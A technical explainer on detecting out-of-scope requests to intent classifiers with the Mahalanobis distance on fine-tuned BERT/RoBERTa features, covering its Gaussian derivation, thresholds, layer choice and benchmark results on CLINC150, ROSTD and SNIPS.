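# Mahalanobis distance on fine-tuned transformer features and its Gaussian assumptions

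## Intent classifiers and requests they were not trained for

An intent classifier reads a short request and assigns it to one intent, the action the user wants, from a fixed list. The intents serve as class labels. For example, a bank's assistant would label "move 100 dollars from my savings to my checking" as "transfer money". Out-of-distribution detection is the task of noticing requests that match no intent on the list. One of the simplest detectors uses a neural network to turn a request into a list of numbers, then measures how far it lies from the known intents using the Mahalanobis distance.

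Suppose a bank's assistant supports three intents, "transfer money", "check balance" and "report lost card", and a customer asks it for a pancake recipe. An ordinary classifier cannot output "none of these", so it returns whichever intent scores highest, and the customer may get an account balance. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, call such requests inevitable, since most users do not know exactly what an assistant can do. They consider it worse to accept a request that fits no intent, which produces a completely wrong answer, than to reject one that does fit, which usually just means the user has to try again.

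A system that detects a request it was not trained for can decline and explain what it does support, ask the user what they meant, or hand the conversation to a person. The last option is especially important at a bank. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023) warned that chatbots that keep customers from human staff can lead to legal violations as well as bad service.

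The right response to a low-confidence request depends on the product. *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (Schneider, Mercier and colleagues, 2026) studied six months of logs from a smartwatch assistant for elderly and chronically ill people in German-speaking countries. About 6–7% of requests fell below the classifier's confidence threshold. Of the 3,030 distinct ones the researchers labelled, about 71% were speech not meant for the assistant, where the right response is silence. Another 24% clearly asked for something the assistant supported, and only 3% clearly asked for something it did not. A watch that picks up background speech is an extreme case, but it shows that a classifier can have low confidence even when the intent is not unknown.

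### From a request to a probability

Most of the classifiers in this literature use an encoder, a neural network that turns a text into numbers. The best known is BERT. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first trained it on books and Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the word pieces at random, blanked out most of those, and had the network predict the originals from the words on both sides. This stage, called pre-training, needs no labels. BERT also puts a special marker in front of every input, and the encoder's final output at that position serves as a summary of the whole text. This summary is the feature vector, written $h$ below, and has 768 numbers in BERT-base. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) found that BERT was significantly undertrained and produced RoBERTa by improving the pre-training.

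To make a classifier, developers add one layer on top. It computes a raw score, or logit, for each of the $K$ intents as a weighted sum of the 768 features, $z = Wh + b$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Fine-tuning trains this whole stack further on labelled requests. For each training request, the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p$ of the correct intent, so it is large when the correct intent gets a low probability. Training adjusts all the parameters to reduce this loss. The encoder changes along with the new layer, so fine-tuning also changes the feature vectors discussed in later sections. Devlin and colleagues note that BERT's summary vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence without fine-tuning.

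Large language models can sort requests without this training, but encoders remain in use because they are fast and cheap. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) reports that a fine-tuned RoBERTa took 2.4 milliseconds per request, while Claude Haiku 4.5, called over the network, took 981. RoBERTa was also more accurate on requests with a known intent, at 96.0% against 89.2%. However, it detected only 58.1% of the requests without a known intent, while Claude Haiku 4.5 detected 85.6%.

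RoBERTa had an advantage in that comparison because its training data included examples of an extra "out of scope" class. Adding such a class only partly solves the problem. When Larson and colleagues trained BERT with 100 out-of-scope examples, it detected 40.3% of the out-of-scope test requests; with 250 examples, it detected 59.2%. Newer models with an explicit "other" option have a related weakness. *Lost in the Fallback* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models of about 4 billion parameters that choose from a list of options. They chose "Other" for between 57% and 94% of the requests from CLINC150, a dataset described below, whose category the instructions had placed under "Other", depending on the model and the wording of the rule. A deeper difficulty is that no set of out-of-scope training examples can cover everything people might ask, so the detectors in this literature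 mostly learn from known intents alone.

### Near, far, and merely worded differently

An in-distribution (ID) input belongs to one of the trained classes and resembles the training data, while an out-of-distribution (OOD) input belongs to none of those classes. Papers on dialogue systems often call OOD inputs "out-of-scope" or "out-of-domain".

OOD inputs vary in how closely they resemble the training data. In *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) contrast asking a banking system for an online TV show with asking it for a banking service it does not offer. The TV request is far-OOD because its topic is clearly different from that of the training data. The unsupported banking request is near-OOD because it shares the topic and style of the known intents and differs only in the action requested.

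Papers define near-OOD and far-OOD differently, so their near-OOD results may not be comparable. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) pairs different datasets for far-OOD, such as newsgroup posts and film reviews. For near-OOD, it treats half of the banking intents in CLINC150 as known and the rest as unknown. The near-OOD group in *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (2023) is more mixed, combining unseen categories of news with tweets that cover familiar topics but have quite different sentence structures.

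A request can be new because it means something new or because it expresses a familiar meaning in unfamiliar words, as when someone reports a lost card by writing "yo my card's gone". In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) call the first kind semantic shift and the second background shift. Their example of semantic shift is a flight-booking system that receives a request for meal vouchers. For background shift, they compare film reviews with book reviews, which use much the same words of praise for different subjects.

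An assistant should reject the request about meal vouchers, but it should usually answer the oddly worded card report. A detector that flags every change of style would turn away customers the assistant could have served. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to tell positive from negative film reviews, then tested it on reviews of local businesses. Its accuracy was 94.4% on the business reviews, compared with 93.8% on the film reviews. But in a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the same kind of move to a new source lowered accuracy by up to 22.6 points.

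### The three datasets

Three collections of requests appear throughout this literature. The table lists their sizes, as reported in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021).

| Dataset | Known intents | Training requests | ID test requests | OOD test requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 150 | 15,000 | 4,500 | 1,000 |
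| ROSTD | 12, or 3 coarse ones | about 30,000 | about 8,600 | about 3,000 |
| SNIPS | 7, minus those held out | about 13,000 before holding out | about 700 before holding out | those of the held-out intents |

For their CLINC150 dataset, Larson and colleagues had crowd workers write requests for 150 intents in ten domains, from banking to small talk. Each intent has 100 training requests, about as many as a team on a small budget could gather. The dataset also includes out-of-scope requests, such as "How are my sports teams doing". Some were mistakes, written for one of the 150 intents but matching none of them. Workers wrote the others from prompts on topics found on sites such as Quora and Wikipedia.

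Larson and colleagues describe CLINC150's out-of-scope requests as similar in style to the known requests and often in topic too. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 of them against two single domains and found four related to banking and none related to credit cards. Both can be true because a request may resemble something among the 150 intents and still be remote from a given domain. For an assistant that does only banking, the out-of-scope set is mostly a far-OOD test. The set also contains labelling errors. Podolskiy and colleagues found a request for today's weather forecast marked as out-of-scope, although weather is one of the 150 intents, so a perfect score could mean that a detector has reproduced wrong labels.

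The known requests in ROSTD come from *Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning for Multilingual Task Oriented Dialog*, for which Schuster, Gupta and colleagues (2018) collected 43,000 English requests about weather, alarms and reminders. Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019) added about 4,590 out-of-domain (OOD) sentences in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*. They showed annotators examples of every known intent, asked them to write sensible sentences that fit none, and had two other people check each sentence. The accepted sentences include "Fix a pot of coffee" and "What color goes well with navy blue?" The coarse version of ROSTD merges intents such as "set alarm" and "cancel alarm" into one class per topic.

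SNIPS, which Coucke, Saade and colleagues (2018) released in *Snips Voice Platform*, contains seven voice-assistant intents, such as getting the weather, playing music and booking a restaurant, but no OOD requests. Lin and Xu (2019), in *Deep Unknown Intent Detection with Margin Loss*, create them by removing some intents from the training data and treating them as "unknown" at test time, keeping 25%, 50% or 75% of the classes as known. Results depend heavily on which intents are removed. One split in *IDALC* (2025) removes "play music" but keeps the similar intent "add to playlist", which makes it a near-OOD test, while another removes "get weather" and "rate book", which are unlike any other intent in the set. Most papers choose the split at random and average over several draws, so a SNIPS figure typically combines easy and hard cases and varies widely between draws.

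### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each request an OOD score and rejects the request if the score reaches a threshold. For example, five ID requests might score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9, and five OOD requests might score 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The ID request with a score of 9 scores higher than four of the five OOD requests.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require a threshold. It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random ID input. The five OOD and five ID requests here form 25 pairs. The OOD requests at 5, 6, 7 and 8 each score higher than four of the ID requests, and the one at 10 scores higher than all five. The OOD request therefore has the higher score in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 84%, compared with 50% for guessing.

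FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the error rate on one group when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the other. With only five requests per group, catching 95% means catching all five. To catch every OOD request, the threshold must be at 5, which also rejects the ID request at 9. That is one error in five, so the FPR95 is 20%. If the aim is instead to keep every ID request, the same detector and scores give an FPR95 of 80%, because the threshold must be above 9 and four of the five OOD requests are then accepted.

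Papers call both versions FPR95. Gangal and colleagues use the first version, treating OOD as the positive class, the one to detect. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) test image classifiers by accepting 95% of the ID images and measuring the share of OOD images that are also accepted. Podolskiy and colleagues report both versions, and their results show that the gap can be large on real data as well: one of their weaker models on CLINC150 had an FPR95 of 31.2% with OOD as the positive class and 50.7% with ID. An FPR95 is nearly useless for comparison unless the paper states which class is positive.

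Neither measure reflects how rare OOD requests are in practice. If 60 requests in 1,000 are OOD, a detector with an FPR95 of 10% (OOD as the positive class) catches 57 of them but also rejects 94 of the 940 requests the assistant supports, so most of the requests it rejects should have been accepted.

### The softmax baseline and its confident mistakes

The standard baseline uses only the probabilities the classifier already computes. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed using the probability of the top class, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), as a measure of confidence. The out-of-distribution (OOD) score is then $1 - \max_k p_k$.

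Softmax probabilities compare the known intents only with each other. Suppose a transfer request gets logits of 4, 1 and 0 for the bank's three intents. The softmax gives "transfer money" a probability of 94%. If the recipe request gets 1, −2 and −3, every logit is three points lower, so the evidence for every intent is weaker. The top probability is still 94%, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The exponential also turns modest differences into lopsided probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

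Text classifiers can also assign a high probability to a known intent when a request belongs to an intent they were not trained on. Zhang and colleagues withheld requests about improving a credit score from training, then blanked out the words these shared with a known intent. One request was left with little more than a wish to make something "better", and RoBERTa assigned it to "credit limit change" with a probability of 0.86.

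The level of MSP is misleading, but it often still ranks inputs correctly, since OOD inputs tend to get somewhat lower top probabilities than ID inputs even when both are high. Results therefore depend heavily on the threshold. Lin and Xu rejected SNIPS requests whose top probability fell below 0.5 and caught almost nothing, scoring between 0 and 8.3 on a scale where 100 is perfect detection. The score of 0 came from the setting with a quarter of the seven intents known, or about two, and with two classes the top probability cannot fall below 0.5. MSP scores far better on AUROC, which doesn't use a fixed threshold. Using a fine-tuned RoBERTa, Podolskiy and colleagues measured an AUROC for MSP of 97.1% on CLINC150, 99.3% on ROSTD and 95.3% on SNIPS.

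An alternative to MSP has to beat those figures, and there is some reason to expect that one could. MSP reduces the 768 numbers of the feature vector to a single probability, and a distance between the feature vectors themselves can replace that probability.

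## How the score is computed and where the Gaussian model comes from

A distance-based detector could represent each intent by the average of its training feature vectors and measure how far a new request lies from the nearest average. Straight-line (Euclidean) distance treats all 768 features alike, although a shift of 0.5 may be routine in one feature and very unusual in another. The Mahalanobis distance, which P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936, corrects for this by comparing each shift with the normal variation in that direction. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) used it to build a detector for image classifiers in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, and researchers working on text later adopted their formulas.

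### The algorithm

The detector needs a trained classifier and its labelled training requests. It leaves the classifier itself unchanged.

1. Run all $N$ training requests through the encoder, and store the feature vector $h_i$ and the intent $y_i$ of each.

2. Average the vectors of each intent $k$, which has $N_k$ training requests, to get its class mean:

$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{N_k} \sum_{i:\, y_i = k} h_i$$

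3. Subtract from every vector the mean of its own class, and pool the differences from all classes into one shared covariance matrix:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k} \sum_{i:\, y_i = k} (h_i - \mu_k)(h_i - \mu_k)^\top$$

4. Invert $\Sigma$. This happens only once, before any new request arrives.

5. For a new request with feature vector $h$, compute the squared distance to every class mean and keep the smallest:

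$$\text{MD}(h) = \min_k \, (h - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_k)$$

6. Reject the request if $\text{MD}(h)$ is above a threshold.

The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the variance of each feature around the class means, and the other entries hold the covariances between pairs of features. Because all intents share the matrix, their Gaussians have the same size and shape and differ only in their means. Estimating a separate matrix for each intent would require far more data. CLINC150 has 100 training requests per intent, which span at most 99 directions around their mean, so a 768 × 768 covariance matrix computed from them has no inverse.

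The role of the inverse is easiest to see along the eigen-directions of $\Sigma$, the perpendicular axes along which the centred training features are uncorrelated. If $v_j$ is the $j$-th axis and its eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ is the variance along it, then

$$(h - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_k) = \sum_j \frac{\left(v_j^\top (h - \mu_k)\right)^2}{\lambda_j}$$

Each term is the squared number of standard deviations between the request and the class mean along one axis. A small shift along an axis where the training features vary little can therefore add more to the score than a large shift along an axis where they vary a lot.

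### Three points in two dimensions

Suppose an encoder produces only two features and the assistant supports two intents, with four training requests each. The vectors for "transfer money" are (3, 0.1), (3, −0.1), (5, 0.1) and (5, −0.1). Those for "check balance" are the same with −3 and −5 in first place. The class means are then (4, 0) and (−4, 0). After step 3 subtracts them, every vector becomes (±1, ±0.1), and the shared covariance is

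$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}$$

The standard deviation is 1 along the first feature and 0.1 along the second. Without the subtraction, the variance of the first feature would be 17, because the gap between the two intents would count as ordinary variation.

| New request | Feature vector | Euclidean distance to the nearest mean | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|---|
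| A | (5, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| B | (4, 0.5) | 0.5 | 25 |
| C | (0, 0) | 4 | 16 |

Point A is one standard deviation from the mean of "transfer money". Point B is half as far from that mean, but in a direction where training requests hardly vary, so it is five standard deviations out and scores $0.5^2 / 0.01 = 25$. Point C is halfway between the two intents, four standard deviations from each mean. B is therefore the closest of the three requests to an intent mean by Euclidean distance but the farthest by Mahalanobis distance.

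### From Gaussian classes to a softmax layer

Lee and colleagues had a theoretical reason for choosing this distance. Suppose that the feature vectors of each class follow a Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions, with its own mean and the shared covariance:

$$p(h \mid k) = \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{d/2} |\Sigma|^{1/2}} \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(h - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_k)\right)$$

The exponent is minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance, so the nearest class is also the one with the highest density at $h$. Now let $\pi_k$ be the share of requests that have intent $k$. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the intent once the feature vector is known:

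$$P(k \mid h) = \frac{\pi_k \, p(h \mid k)}{\sum_j \pi_j \, p(h \mid j)}$$

Multiplying out the squared distance produces three terms:

$$(h - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_k) = h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h - 2\mu_k^\top \Sigma^{-1} h + \mu_k^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_k$$

The first term is quadratic in $h$ but does not depend on the class. It contributes the same factor to the numerator and to every part of the denominator, so it cancels, as does the constant in front of the exponential. What remains is

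$$P(k \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_k^\top h + b_k}}{\sum_j e^{w_j^\top h + b_j}}, \qquad w_k = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_k, \qquad b_k = -\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_k^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu_k + \log \pi_k$$

This is the form of a softmax layer, with $w_k$ as the weights and $b_k$ as the bias of class $k$. The model is called linear discriminant analysis. If the classes had different covariances, the quadratic terms would not cancel, so the logits would not be linear in the features.

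The cancellation also explains what the distance can add to the maximum softmax probability (MSP). In the two-dimensional example, with both intents equally common, the weights are (4, 0) and (−4, 0), and the probability of "transfer money" is $1/(1 + e^{-8h_1})$, where $h_1$ is the first feature. The second feature has no effect. Point C gets a probability of 50% for each intent, so MSP would flag it. Point B gets a probability about $10^{-14}$ below 1 for one intent, although it is five standard deviations from that intent's mean. The 25 in its Mahalanobis score comes entirely from the quadratic term that the softmax formula drops.

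### Why the argument does not run backwards

Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to a softmax layer. Lee and colleagues start from the other end, with a network that already has a softmax layer, and suggest that its features "might also follow the class-conditional Gaussian distribution". The "might" is needed, because many other distributions lead to a softmax layer too. Take any non-negative function $g$ for which the following densities exist:

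$$p(h \mid k) = \frac{g(h)\, e^{w_k^\top h}}{Z_k}$$

Here $Z_k$ is the constant that makes the density of class $k$ integrate to one. The factor $g(h)$ cancels in Bayes' rule, as the quadratic term did, and $Z_k$ becomes part of the bias. The Gaussian model is the special case $g(h) = e^{-h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h / 2}$.

Class probabilities can follow a softmax exactly even when the features are plainly not Gaussian. For example, a single feature $h$ might always lie between −1 and 1, with density proportional to $e^{h}$ in one class and to $e^{-h}$ in the other. If the classes are equally common, the probability of the first class given $h$ is $e^{h}/(e^{h} + e^{-h})$, which is a softmax. Each density is highest at one end of the range and drops to zero beyond it, so neither is bell-shaped.

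The cross-entropy loss depends on the features only through the class probabilities, so lowering it does not require $g$ to take any particular shape. The softmax weights do not determine the Mahalanobis score either, because the score also depends on the spread of the features, which has to be computed from the training features. If the second feature in the example had a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.1 in both intents, the weights and all the class probabilities would stay the same, but the score of point B would fall from 25 to 0.25.

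Lee and colleagues also offered some experimental support. On three image datasets, they assigned each test image to the class with the nearest mean by Mahalanobis distance, and this was about as accurate as the same network's softmax layer. The result matters because classifiers built on a model of each class's distribution often do worse than a softmax when trained from scratch. But accuracy depends only on which mean is nearest, while out-of-distribution (OOD) detection depends on how far away it is. A network could match the softmax's accuracy with features that are far from Gaussian, so whether real features are Gaussian has to be tested separately.

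### First results on images and on intents

The detector can work even if the argument for it is incomplete. Lee and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and used SVHN's photographs of house numbers as OOD inputs. The Mahalanobis score on the last features reached an AUROC of 93.9%, compared with 89.9% for MSP.

Xu, He and colleagues (2020) appear to have been the first to use Mahalanobis distance in intent detection, in *A Deep Generative Distance-Based Classifier for Out-of-Domain Detection with Mahalanobis Space*. Their encoder was a BiLSTM, an older type of network than transformers like BERT, which reads a sentence word by word in both directions. They replaced the usual cross-entropy loss with Lin and Xu's margin loss, which forces the classes further apart. Like Lin and Xu, they withheld some intents to serve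 as unknown ones, and they averaged over ten random draws. They reported F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that is high only if the detector catches most unknown requests and most of its rejections are correct.

They also tested Euclidean distance to the class means, which makes it possible to measure how much the covariance matrix added. On SNIPS with a quarter of the intents known, it raised F1 from 85.6 to 89.2. The best earlier detector they compared, which looks for points in sparsely populated regions, scored 79.2. On CLINC150, the covariance matrix never added more than 0.6 points. On ATIS, a set of flight-booking requests with 18 intents, Euclidean distance did better with half the intents known (75.4 against 72.8) and with three quarters known (43.7 against 42.1). In this early test, then, most of the benefit came simply from measuring distance to class means. Fine-tuned transformers produce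 different features, so this result may not carry over to them.

### Setting the threshold

If the features were Gaussian, the threshold could be calculated from theory alone. The squared distance from a feature vector to the mean of its true class would be a sum of 768 squared standard normal variables, one for each eigen-direction, so it would follow a chi-squared distribution with 768 degrees of freedom. This distribution has a mean of 768 and a standard deviation of about 39, and 95% of its values lie below about 834. An ordinary request would therefore score far above zero, because hundreds of small deviations add up.

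In the two-dimensional example, the 95% point is about 6, so the detector would accept point A, which scores 1, and reject B and C, which score 25 and 16.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this kind of threshold to detect abnormal screens in Atari games. They reduced the features of a game-playing network to fewer dimensions and used a separate covariance for each possible action. Strictly, only the distance to the true class follows the chi-squared distribution, but their proposition assigns that distribution to the smallest distance over all classes. The smallest distance is never larger than the distance to the true class, so with known means and covariance a threshold of 834 would reject at most 5% of in-distribution (ID) requests. The difference hardly matters when the classes are well separated.

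The average squared distance from the training vectors to their own class means cannot be used to test the Gaussian assumption. It equals the number of dimensions for any training data with an invertible $\Sigma$, because $\Sigma$ is computed from the same vectors. An average of 768 for 768-dimensional features therefore matches the chi-squared mean whether or not the features are Gaussian. In the example, all eight training requests lie at a squared distance of exactly 2 from their class mean. This average matches a two-dimensional Gaussian, but a real Gaussian sample would have scores scattered from near 0 to above 6. A test of the assumption has to use the spread of the scores or their values on new data.

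In practice, developers set the threshold by scoring a held-out set of ID requests and picking the value that keeps a chosen share of them, often 95%. *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2021) states this rule. With the 3,000 validation requests of CLINC150, the threshold would be the 2,850th smallest score. The requests have to be held out because the encoder, the means and the covariance are all fitted to the training set, so training requests tend to score lower than new ones.

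A threshold chosen this way needs no Gaussian assumption. It should reject about 5% of supported requests as long as users keep writing like those in the held-out set. ID data alone can't show how many OOD requests it will catch. If the features aren't Gaussian, the figure of 834 may be useless while the ranking of requests, which is all that AUROC measures, remains good.

### Is the smallest distance the best possible test?

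Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, claims that rejecting inputs whose smallest Mahalanobis distance exceeds a threshold is the optimal test. The argument relies on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, by which, if the densities of ID and OOD inputs, $p_{\text{ID}}$ and $p_{\text{OOD}}$, are both known, thresholding the likelihood ratio $p_{\text{ID}}(h)/p_{\text{OOD}}(h)$ catches at least as many OOD inputs as any other test with the same rate of false alarms. Ray assumes Gaussian classes with a shared covariance and an OOD density that is constant over the region of interest. The denominator is then constant, so the best test rejects inputs where the ID density is low.

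The trouble comes in the next step, from the ID density to the smallest distance. Writing $d_k$ for the squared distance to class $k$, the density is a sum over all classes:

$$p_{\text{ID}}(h) \propto \sum_k \pi_k \, e^{-d_k/2}$$

Ray's proof bounds the difference between the logarithm of this sum and $-\tfrac{1}{2}\min_k d_k$, then concludes that the two always rank inputs identically. However, a bounded difference does not guarantee identical rankings. For example, with two equally common classes, a point at a squared distance of 4 from both means has a sum of $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-2} + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-2} \approx 0.135$. A second point, at 3.9 from one mean and very far from the other, has a sum of about $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-1.95} \approx 0.071$. The first point has nearly twice the density and is the more plausible ID input, but its Mahalanobis score is higher, so the detector would reject it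 first.

The two rankings agree if the classes are equally common and a single class dominates the sum at every point. The theorem needs this condition but does not state it. The omission matters little in practice, because with $K$ equally common intents, the rankings can order two inputs differently only if their scores differ by less than $2 \log K$. That is about 10 for the 150 intents of CLINC150, compared with a standard deviation of 39 for Gaussian ID scores. To get the exact ranking, one can use $-\log \sum_k \pi_k e^{-d_k/2}$ as the score, since the algorithm already computes all the distances.

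The theorem's assumptions are a bigger problem. Ray states it for feature vectors scaled to length one, which lie on a sphere and so cannot follow a Gaussian with an invertible covariance. The constant OOD density is also hard to believe for a banking assistant, because users ask for unsupported banking services far more often than they send random strings of words. If OOD requests cluster near the known intents, the ratio also depends on $p_{\text{OOD}}$, and a low ID density is no longer the best criterion.

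Plain Mahalanobis distance also did poorly in Ray's own measurements on images. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, its average AUROC over three OOD sets was 67.9%, the lowest of the twelve detectors, while MSP had 86.7%. On the house numbers it reached 60.7%, where Lee and colleagues had measured 93.9% with a different network trained on the same pictures. A gap that large suggests that the score's performance depends on the quality of the network's features.

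### Which layers to use

An encoder produces features at every layer, and the score can be computed from any of them. Lee and colleagues computed class means and a covariance for each of several layers, then took a weighted sum of the resulting scores. They did this because early layers, which respond to simpler visual patterns, often separated OOD images better than the final features. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and images of house numbers as the OOD data, combining the layers raised the AUROC from 93.9% to 98.4%.

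They also altered each test image very slightly in the direction that lowers its distance to the nearest class, which tends to widen the gap between ID and OOD images. With both additions, the AUROC was 99.1%. The basic last-layer score did not beat ODIN, the strongest earlier method in their comparison, which reached 96.7%. Most text researchers use a simpler detector than the one that produced the 99.1% result, which made the method well known.

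Choosing the layer weights requires examples of both ID and OOD inputs. Lee and colleagues used 1,000 images of each, with the OOD images drawn from the same dataset as the test. When they replaced the OOD images with adversarial ones, meaning ID images altered to fool the classifier, the results were often about as good. But for a network trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and tested on house numbers, the AUROC fell from 98.4% to 84.4%. Ray, also working with images, found a smaller benefit from a second layer. A system that combines the distance with two other signals scored 93.7% with two layers and 92.7% with only the last.

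Neither addition transfers easily to text. Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing the Generalization for Intent Classification and Out-of-Domain Detection in SLU*, point out that words are discrete and cannot be changed slightly as pixels can. They also report that summing Mahalanobis scores over the layers of BERT-type intent classifiers made detection much worse, which they attribute to the differences between the lower and upper layers. Their variant uses only the stages between the last transformer layer and the classification layer. It passes the earlier of these stages through the tanh function, which maps every number into the range from −1 to 1, before computing their distances.

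The best evidence for using several layers in text comes from Xu, Ren and colleagues, though they worked in a different setting, without intent labels. For BERT and RoBERTa, they fitted one Gaussian per layer to all the training requests together, then fed the 12 distances into a one-class support vector machine, a standard method for detecting outliers. The table shows the AUROC on CLINC150 for encoders with no further training.

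| Input to the outlier detector | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Raw features of the best single layer | 64.6% | 59.9% |
| Euclidean distances from all 12 layers | 55.3% | 56.9% |
| Mahalanobis distances from all 12 layers | 76.7% | 78.6% |

The gain in the last row can't be attributed to the extra layers alone, because the single-layer detector worked on raw features and did not use Mahalanobis distance. The middle row suggests that much of the gain came from the covariance, since 12 layers with Euclidean distance did worse than one layer with raw features. All these figures are far below the 97.1% that MSP reaches on the same dataset with a RoBERTa fine-tuned on the intents.

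The experiment shows that the best layer varies. The top layer gave the best results with both encoders for telling film reviews from other kinds of text, but a middle or lower layer was usually best on CLINC150. A developer who has no OOD examples cannot know in advance which layer to pick, which is a reason to combine layers when the encoder has not been fine-tuned.

Recent work also varies in which layers it uses. In *TrustMix*, Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026) use a label-free Mahalanobis distance to decide how far to trust a model's predictions. They report that averaging over intermediate layers improves the signal in deeper networks. They use all 12 blocks of an image transformer, but only the final features of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT that they fine-tuned on product reviews. The last layer is also the usual choice for intent classifiers. It requires no layer weights and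 therefore no OOD examples, and the unqualified term "Mahalanobis score" refers to this version.

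## What fine-tuning does to the feature space

The covariance matrix added at most 0.6 points of F1 on CLINC150 with the BiLSTM of Xu, He and colleagues. The Mahalanobis score became a standard method for intents after Podolskiy and colleagues computed it on fine-tuned transformers. Their results need an explanation because the cross-entropy loss depends only on class probabilities, not on any distance.

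### The benchmark on intents

Podolskiy and colleagues compared several ways of turning a request into numbers. The simplest, a bag of words, records only which words occur. Two older networks, a convolutional neural network (CNN) and an LSTM, start from a fixed vector for each word. Podolskiy and colleagues also tested two transformers, BERT and RoBERTa, each in several sizes. They trained the classifiers only on known intents and tuned them to classify requests with those intents accurately.

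They also tested the likelihood ratio of Gangal and colleagues, until then the best detector for dialogue data. It uses two language models to estimate how probable a request is, one trained on the known requests and the other on noisy copies of them. A request looks OOD if its probability under the first model is low compared with its probability under the second.

The table shows the average AUROC over ten runs, in percent.

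| Detector | CLINC150 | ROSTD | ROSTD, coarse | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words, MSP | 91.5 | 94.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 |
| Likelihood ratio | 91.4 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 83.5 |
| CNN, MSP | 94.1 | 95.2 | 97.0 | 93.7 |
| CNN, Mahalanobis | 95.2 | 98.1 | 99.0 | 87.1 |
| RoBERTa, MSP | 97.1 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 95.3 |
| RoBERTa, Mahalanobis | 98.4 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.6 |

RoBERTa with the Mahalanobis score came first on every dataset. The gaps look small because all the figures are close to 100. On CLINC150, MSP put 2.9% of the ID–OOD pairs in the wrong order, compared with 1.6% for the Mahalanobis score. On SNIPS, the error also fell by about half, from 4.7% to 2.4%, but that result is less certain because the standard deviations were 2.8 points for MSP and 1.9 for the Mahalanobis score.

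The Mahalanobis distance does not improve OOD detection with every encoder. With the CNN on SNIPS, switching from MSP to the Mahalanobis score lowered the AUROC from 93.7% to 87.1%. The ROSTD results also deserve some caution because a bag of words reached 98.0% on the coarse version, so vocabulary alone is enough to identify most of its OOD requests.

Larger transformers did better than smaller ones on CLINC150, and slightly better on ROSTD. Distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, made MSP worse but hardly affected the Mahalanobis score. RoBERTa also beat BERT-base, which reached 97.3% with the Mahalanobis score on CLINC150. Podolskiy and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa's larger and more varied pre-training data explains the improvement, but RoBERTa's developers also changed other parts of the pre-training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data.

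All this depends on having plenty of training requests. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (Talur, Smirnov and Missault, 2023) repeated the comparison with only five requests per intent. The Mahalanobis score's advantage over MSP almost vanished on CLINC150 (94.3% against 94.1%), and it did worse than MSP on ROSTD (85.1% against 92.1%) and SNIPS (76.6% against 89.3%). The main cause is a poor estimate of the covariance matrix.

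### What a 6.8% error rate means in practice

At the threshold that catches 95% of CLINC150's OOD requests, RoBERTa rejects 6.8% of known requests with the Mahalanobis score and 11.6% with MSP.

Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 requests, of which 200 are OOD. The Mahalanobis detector catches 190 of the OOD requests but also wrongly rejects about 666 of the other 9,800. About 22% of its 856 rejections are therefore correct, compared with 14% for MSP.

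This problem is hard to see on the CLINC150 benchmark because 1,000 of its 5,500 test requests are OOD. At that share, 76% of rejections would be correct with the same error rates.

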